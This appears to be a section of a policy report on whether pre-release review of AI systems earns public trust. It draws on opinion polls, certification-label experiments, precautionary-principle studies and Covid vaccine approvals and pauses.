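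Visible benefit fits these cases better as an explanation. Infertile couples could see what IVF did for them, but the main GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects and gave shoppers little. The tomato purée, which was cheaper, sold well. Insulin is a closer comparison with GM crops because it relies on the same basic technique. Companies have made it with genetically modified bacteria since 1982, and diabetics have used it with little protest. Visible benefit may matter for embryo research too. In the 2026 survey, majorities in Britain, Spain and the Netherlands supported editing an embryo's genes to prevent a severe disease, although none of these countries allows it and no regulator has yet approved a clinic to do it.

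Trust in the institution probably mattered too. The HFEA was new and separate from ministers, while assurances about GM food came from a government that had just been wrong about the safety of beef. But BSE can't be the whole explanation, since many European countries with few cases also turned against GM food.

The public accepted embryo research more readily than GM soybeans even though its moral stakes were higher, so high moral stakes alone are not enough to make people reject a technology. People may judge the two differently because they only have to tolerate embryo research done by others, whereas unlabelled soya ends up in their own food. Campaigning clearly affected both outcomes. Scientists organised well in the 1980s and patients' families supported them, while environmental groups led the campaign against GM crops and supermarkets gave in quickly. Campaigners also choose issues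 on which they expect support, so their success partly reflects existing public opinion as well as influencing it.

A comparison of so few cases can't show how much each of these explanations contributed. British embryo research had a visible benefit, an independent regulator and a strong campaign behind it, and GM crops in Europe had none of these, so any one of them could account for the difference. Public distrust may also have led to strict review, rather than the other way round. Europe adopted its strictest rules after the public had turned against GM food, so strict review and distrust would appear together even if the review reassured people. Experiments can show whether hearing about a precaution calms or worries people, but not how living with a regulator for ten years affects them.

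## Whether review earns public trust: polls and experiments

Policymakers often assume that the right rules will make people trust AI, an idea that Tamò‐Larrieux, Guitton and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating for trust*, see behind initiatives in Europe, the United States and elsewhere. Three questions need separate answers: whether people want review, whether they trust a system more after hearing that it passed one, and whether a failure lowers their trust. Polls are good evidence only on the first, and the other two need experiments, which are much rarer. Of the 251 publications on attitudes to AI that Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 12% used experiments within surveys.

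### What people ask for

A large majority of Americans say they want AI reviewed before release. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, which the polling company sponsored itself. In the survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share supported making companies publish the results of their safety tests. Letting the federal government block a system "found to pose a risk" was supported by 80%.

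These figures probably overstate how firm people's opinions are. Support for independent review and opposition to it add up to 100%, so people apparently couldn't say they were unsure. Verasight did allow that answer when it asked who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety. On that question, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% weren't sure.

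The AI Policy Institute, which wants governments to act against catastrophic risks from AI, asked about oversight in eight different ways. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) puts support between 59% and 78%, depending on the wording. The participants were 1,007 likely voters who had signed up for online survey panels, and they answered on June 10 and 11. Since the institute has a side in the debate, it helps that it published its questions in full, in *AI Toplines* (2026). Five of the eight were:

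| Question | For more oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safeguards, or no rules for developers | 78% | 8% |
| Formal review before wide release, or stepping in mainly after problems occur | 68% | 20% |
| Required government review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Safety standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose government tests for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

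The 78% is the least informative figure because the alternative was extreme, leaving users responsible for all illegal activity and putting no new rules on the companies that make the models. The 59% is more impressive than it looks because people had just read the critics' argument that testing could slow American AI development.

The question about formal review came closest to the dispute over early release, but it didn't describe the other side fairly. Under the alternative in the question, the government would "rely mostly on companies to test their own AI models" and intervene mainly after something went wrong. The question left out the close monitoring and fast correction that supporters of early release also want. It also compared review to the approval of new drugs, a process many people probably view favorably.

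Poll answers can change a lot depending on the alternative offered. Of the voters the institute polled, 63% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's when the only other choice was no regulation, but only 21% did when the other choice was compulsory safeguards. A poll that asked people to choose between review and a well-designed system of monitoring and recalls might therefore produce a much closer result than 68% to 20%.

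Sponsors with other priorities get similar answers, though. Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% would put speed first. When asked who should test systems before release, with more than one choice allowed, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company itself.

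### Why people who want review may still distrust AI

People who distrust AI may want it reviewed but still not trust it afterwards. Consistent with this, Vigers and Lall report that 30% of people who wanted to keep the safety rules trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who put speed first. The simplest explanation is that distrust makes people want rules. If so, a poll in which 89% want review may partly measure how many people are worried.

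Public trust in how businesses use AI is low. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a series of surveys with Bentley University, reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

People also have doubts about the likely reviewers. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that, in a May survey of 2,064 adults, two thirds thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that people use AI appropriately. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought the rules that AI companies propose for themselves mainly serve the companies, and only 9% thought they mainly protect the public.

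A review also can't reassure people who have never heard of it. Verasight ran its survey less than a week after the U.S. government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether the model was safe, 30% of respondents chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Most Americans had therefore not followed this dramatic intervention, and they are even less likely to know about tests that the government keeps classified.

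### Labels that raised trust

Researchers can test the effect of review more directly by telling people that a system has passed one. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 Swiss adults to each rate their trust in two AI systems from 0 to 100. One system was used where the stakes were low, such as recommending music, and the other where they were high, such as diagnosing a disease or deciding on a loan. Participants then learned about a real Swiss label for digital services, which a company earns by passing an audit against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. They rated the same two systems again, supposing that each had the label.

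With the label, average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 when the stakes were high and from 66.7 to 73.3 when they were low. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8 points for high stakes and 5 for low. These are useful gains, but people still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one, such as a system that recommends music. Only 55% agreed that the label dealt with their concerns. In separate interviews with 12 people, some pointed out that it didn't show how often the AI was right.

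The study's design may have exaggerated the effect. All participants rated the systems first without the label and then with it, so they could easily guess what the researchers expected. Comparing randomly assigned groups largely avoids this problem.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used random groups in three experiments. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company whose AI system, MyJob, would decide whether to invite them to an interview. Some saw a label for trustworthy AI and some didn't. The researchers measured two kinds of trust on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust is the belief that the system is competent and reliable, and affective trust is the belief that it is honest and cares about the user. The third experiment also covered university admissions and recommendations for music and television series.

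| Experiment | Participants | Gain in cognitive trust | Gain in affective trust | Gain in intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, simple label | 128, mostly young and in Germany | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 2, simple label | 232 in total, recruited in the same way | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| 2, label listing seven principles | (same experiment) | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| 3, label listing seven principles | 846, chosen to resemble the British population | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

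The gains varied a lot. The simple label had about twice as much effect in the second experiment as in the first, although the researchers recruited participants in the same way for both. The third experiment is the best guide because it had the largest and most representative sample, and its gains were the smallest or close to it. Even these gains may be too high, because the researchers told the comparison group that the system had not received a label, which could have lowered the system's ratings. Outside an experiment, people usually aren't told that a system lacks a label.

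Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, de Almeida and colleagues found that the label worked about equally well for high and low stakes. They suggest that people take the label as a sign that somebody has already considered the risks. If so, labels would be convenient for companies, but people may not ask whether the audit was strict enough for a system that decides who gets a job.

### Distrust of systems without a label

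de Almeida and colleagues also tested whether a label on one system affects trust in others. In the third experiment, everyone rated a second system that had no label. People who had just seen a labelled system gave the second one 0.30 points less cognitive trust than people who had seen no label, and their intention to use it was 0.29 points lower. Affective trust fell by 0.13 points, which could easily be chance.

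A labelling scheme could therefore raise trust in reviewed systems but lower average trust in AI if few systems qualify. Suppose that each labelled system gains 0.79 points of cognitive trust and each unlabelled one loses 0.30, as in the experiment, and that people use all systems equally. If 10% of systems have a label, average trust falls by about 0.2 points. Average trust rises only if more than about 28% have one. This calculation is rough because people who see labels every day may pay less attention to them.

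People are right to be wary of a system that has no label because it failed the audit. But if the developer is a small company that couldn't afford the audit or is still waiting for one, the missing label hurts a product that may be just as safe. De Almeida and colleagues warn that slow or biased certification would make this problem worse.

### Safeguards that made little difference

Telling people about safeguards doesn't always raise trust. *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, by Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, reports two experiments on three imaginary projects of the Belgian federal government. One would use AI to find damaged roads, another to predict tax fraud, and the third to follow crowds through their mobile phones. All participants read that independent experts had questions about privacy and data security, and that it isn't always clear why such a program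 reaches a decision. The researchers randomly varied which safeguards participants read about.

In the first experiment, the safeguards included supervision by independent data lawyers, a promise that every decision would be explainable, and limits on the data. In the second, trained civil servants would make the final decisions, check the projects for discrimination and keep a permanent record of access to the data. None of these safeguards clearly changed people's trust, their support for the projects or their willingness to share data. The discrimination checks and access records may have helped slightly, but this result wasn't robust. The second experiment used different safeguards and different people, so it is only partly a replication of the first.

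People's existing views mattered far more. Those concerned about privacy consistently trusted the projects less. One participant called privacy "the magic word government uses when it suits them". Kleizen and colleagues also interviewed officials and people from non-governmental organisations. The officials were generally optimistic that better safeguards would make people trust a project. The interviewees from non-governmental organisations paid little attention to a project's own safeguards and judged it by past scandals elsewhere.

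These results may be consistent with those of the label experiments. People who saw a label learned that outside experts had checked a system and that it had passed. The Belgian participants mostly read a government's promises about its own projects, just after hearing about experts' doubts. People may well trust an independent verdict more than a promise, which would fit the finding that 72% of Americans want independent experts to do the testing. But the experiments also differed in country, type of system and measure of trust, so this is only a plausible explanation. A better test would describe the same system to everyone and vary only who had checked it.

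*Designing for trust* (Leidorf-Tidå and König, 2026) suggests that people's opinion of the regulator may matter more than their opinion of the AI system, since few people can judge the system themselves. In the paper's experiment, people in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden choose between regulatory arrangements that involve different groups. Their choices can show which kind of regulator people expect to work best, but not whether they would trust AI more under it. Biały and colleagues similarly suggest that patients may trust a diagnostic tool partly because they trust the health system that uses it. A new AI regulator would have no reputation to draw on at first.

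### Precautions that worry people

A precaution can also make people think a danger is real. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested this with radiation from mobile phones and masts, which has no established health risks at permitted levels. In 2003, 246 people, mostly young students and employees of an Austrian university, read that an international commission considered current limits safe. Some also read about one of three precautions: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from places such as schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's limits, which are ten times as strict in some areas.

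People who read about any of the precautions felt more threatened than those who didn't. In a second experiment with 84 people, the precaution was to involve residents in deciding where to put masts. It didn't significantly change how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health.

The wording of the texts may explain part of this. They described local communities and authorities as asking for more than the experts thought necessary, so readers could have lost trust because officials seemed to disagree rather than because of the precaution. The samples were also small and far from representative, and Wiedemann and Schütz called for further experiments before anyone drew practical conclusions.

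Later research has found weaker effects. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* reports that a 2020 systematic review found that precautionary advice slightly raised worry about phones and masts, but did not significantly affect worry about this type of radiation in general. The effects on trust were inconsistent.

Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, ran a much larger test with 1,040 people in Germany and 1,129 in Greece. Some read only basic information about radio-frequency radiation, while others also read how to reduce their exposure when using a phone. The advice didn't lower trust in the authorities or make people more worried. It raised their estimate of the risk to someone who takes no precautions, and it made them feel more able to protect themselves.

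One group read an additional explanation that precaution deals with uncertain risks and prevention with known ones. The researchers had hoped this would reassure people, but the group perceived more risk than people who read only the basic information. So officials who explain at length why they are being careful may reassure people less than those who simply say what to do.

This study weakens the earlier finding but doesn't overturn it, because it tested tips for individuals, while Wiedemann and Schütz tested official measures such as stricter limits, which are more like reviewing an AI system. Greece has stricter limits than Germany, and its people are more worried and trust the authorities less. The limits may have alarmed people, but worried people may just as well have demanded them, as Europeans probably did with genetically modified crops.

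AI review is perhaps less likely to cause alarm than precautions against phone masts. Many people had never thought of a mast as dangerous until somebody proposed to move it. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 56% of voters were already more concerned than excited about AI, and 18% were more excited than concerned. Most of them would learn little from news of a safety test that they didn't already suspect. Review could cause more alarm about risks that few people have heard of, such as a model helping somebody to design a pathogen.

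### What happened with Covid vaccines

In 2020, before any Covid vaccine was available, the political scientist Sarah Kreps and colleagues asked 1,971 American adults to choose between hypothetical ones. Some had full approval from the FDA and others only emergency authorisation, which requires less evidence. People were about 3 percentage points less likely to choose a vaccine with emergency authorisation than an otherwise identical one with full approval. Raising a vaccine's effectiveness from 50% to 90% made people about 16 points more likely to choose it.

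The stricter review therefore earned some extra trust, but much less than a better vaccine did. However, people know that a vaccine is 90% effective only because somebody ran a large trial, and companies run such trials mainly because of regulators. Review may build more trust through the evidence it produces than through the official approval at the end.

Polls about approval were also a poor guide to behaviour. In June 2021, the health research organisation KFF found that 31% of unvaccinated American adults said they would be more likely to get a vaccine with full approval. But about two thirds of all adults either thought the vaccines already had full approval or didn't know, so many of the 31% were probably expressing a general worry about safety. The FDA fully approved the first vaccine that August, and no lasting surge in first doses followed.

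In April 2021, American regulators also had to respond publicly to a possible failure. They paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days after six women, out of nearly seven million people who had received it, developed a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot. The polling company YouGov found that the share of Americans who considered this vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37%. Opinions of the other vaccines barely changed.

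Something similar had happened in Europe a month earlier, when several countries paused AstraZeneca's vaccine. Most people in Germany, France and Spain then told YouGov it was unsafe. In Britain, which kept using it, 77% still considered it safe. The pauses may have caused some of this difference, but Britons may also have trusted the vaccine because British scientists had developed it and many people there had already had a dose without trouble.

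The effect of a pause is hard to separate from the effect of the news that prompted it. If regulators had said nothing and the clots had become public later, trust might have fallen further, and for all the vaccines. Still, the polls suggest that even a quick, careful response to a very rare problem can greatly reduce trust in a product. People who favour early release and fast correction should expect this loss of trust, which is probably greater if corrections are frequent.

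### When one system's failure hurts others

Distrust of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine mostly did not spread to other vaccines, but distrust of one AI system may spread to others. In 2023, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung reported 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants in total, on how people react to mistakes in government services. Some participants read about an error by an AI system, for example in deciding on someone's benefits, and others read about the same error by a human official. They then judged how likely a different AI system, or a different official, was to make a mistake.

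People generalised more from the AI system's error than from the official's. The researchers attribute this to people believing that AI systems are much alike but knowing that humans differ. The belief about AI is partly correct, because many products run on the same few models and share their faults. But a mistake by a simple program that calculates benefits is very weak evidence about a chatbot. The organisations that Kleizen and colleagues interviewed reasoned similarly when they judged new projects by old scandals.

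This gives developers another reason to do too little testing. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a failure would cost a developer $20 million in lost customers and cost ten other developers $10 million each because people would trust their products less too. Preventing the failure is worth $120 million to the industry but only $20 million to that developer, so it won't run a $50 million test that would catch the fault. The other developers can hardly sue over lost trust the way victims can sue over an injury. Review before release, or an industry standard that every developer has to meet, could correct this.

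The experiments measured what people thought minutes after reading about one failure, so they don't show how long the distrust lasts. National polls suggest that trust also depends on things other than failures. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose gradually from 2023 to 2025, even though reports of AI incidents increased sharply in 2025. When trust fell in 2026, the share of people who expected AI to destroy jobs also rose. The survey can't show how much of the fall was due to failures, fears about work or anything else.

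Labels might limit the spread of distrust by helping people tell systems apart. But a label that many systems share could also spread distrust further. If a certified hiring system turned out to discriminate, people might reasonably lose confidence in every system with the same certificate. No experiment described here tested what happens when a labelled system fails.

### Trust that a system has not earned

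Increasing trust in AI is a good aim only if the systems deserve it. A picture of a label and a paragraph about a panel of experts made people trust MyJob more, even though MyJob doesn't exist and nobody had tested it. A worthless certificate could probably increase trust too, which is the risk in Carpenter's theory of consumer confidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 hiring systems are sound and 30 are faulty. A careful auditor labels 63 of the sound systems and, by mistake, three of the faulty ones. About 95% of the labelled systems are then sound, compared with 21% of the rest, so people benefit from trusting the label and avoiding systems without one. If a careless auditor gives out the same number of labels at random, about 70% of systems are sound with or without a label, so the label doesn't help people choose. An experiment that only measures how much a label raises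 trust would give the same result for both auditors if their labels looked the same.

Some of the people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed saw this danger and worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Interviewees also wanted to know how the auditors had chosen and weighted the criteria, and insisted that auditors have no financial ties to the companies. But most people won't read an audit report, so they need somebody else, such as a journalist or a rival auditor, to check the auditors and publicize any problems they find.

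*Trust AI regulation?* (2025) supports this with a mathematical model in which users, developers and regulators adapt to one another. If users trust AI only when regulators are effective, and regulation isn't too expensive, regulators do their job, developers build safer systems and users come to trust those systems. A plausible reason is that regulators gain little from working hard if people will trust them anyway. Some public distrust can therefore be useful if it responds to evidence.

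The Belgian results look less discouraging from this point of view, because if a short list of promises had won people over, a government could have gained trust without keeping any of them. Kleizen and colleagues think safeguards are more likely to earn trust slowly, by preventing the scandals people remember. That benefit would not appear in a ten-minute experiment, and it depends on the safeguards working.

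Researchers could test whether labels produce deserved trust by telling participants how the audit was done as well as its result. Half could read that auditors had spent three months testing a system on real applications, and the other half that auditors had spent an afternoon reading the company's documents. If both groups trusted the system equally, a label would be a poor way to inform people, however much it raised their trust.
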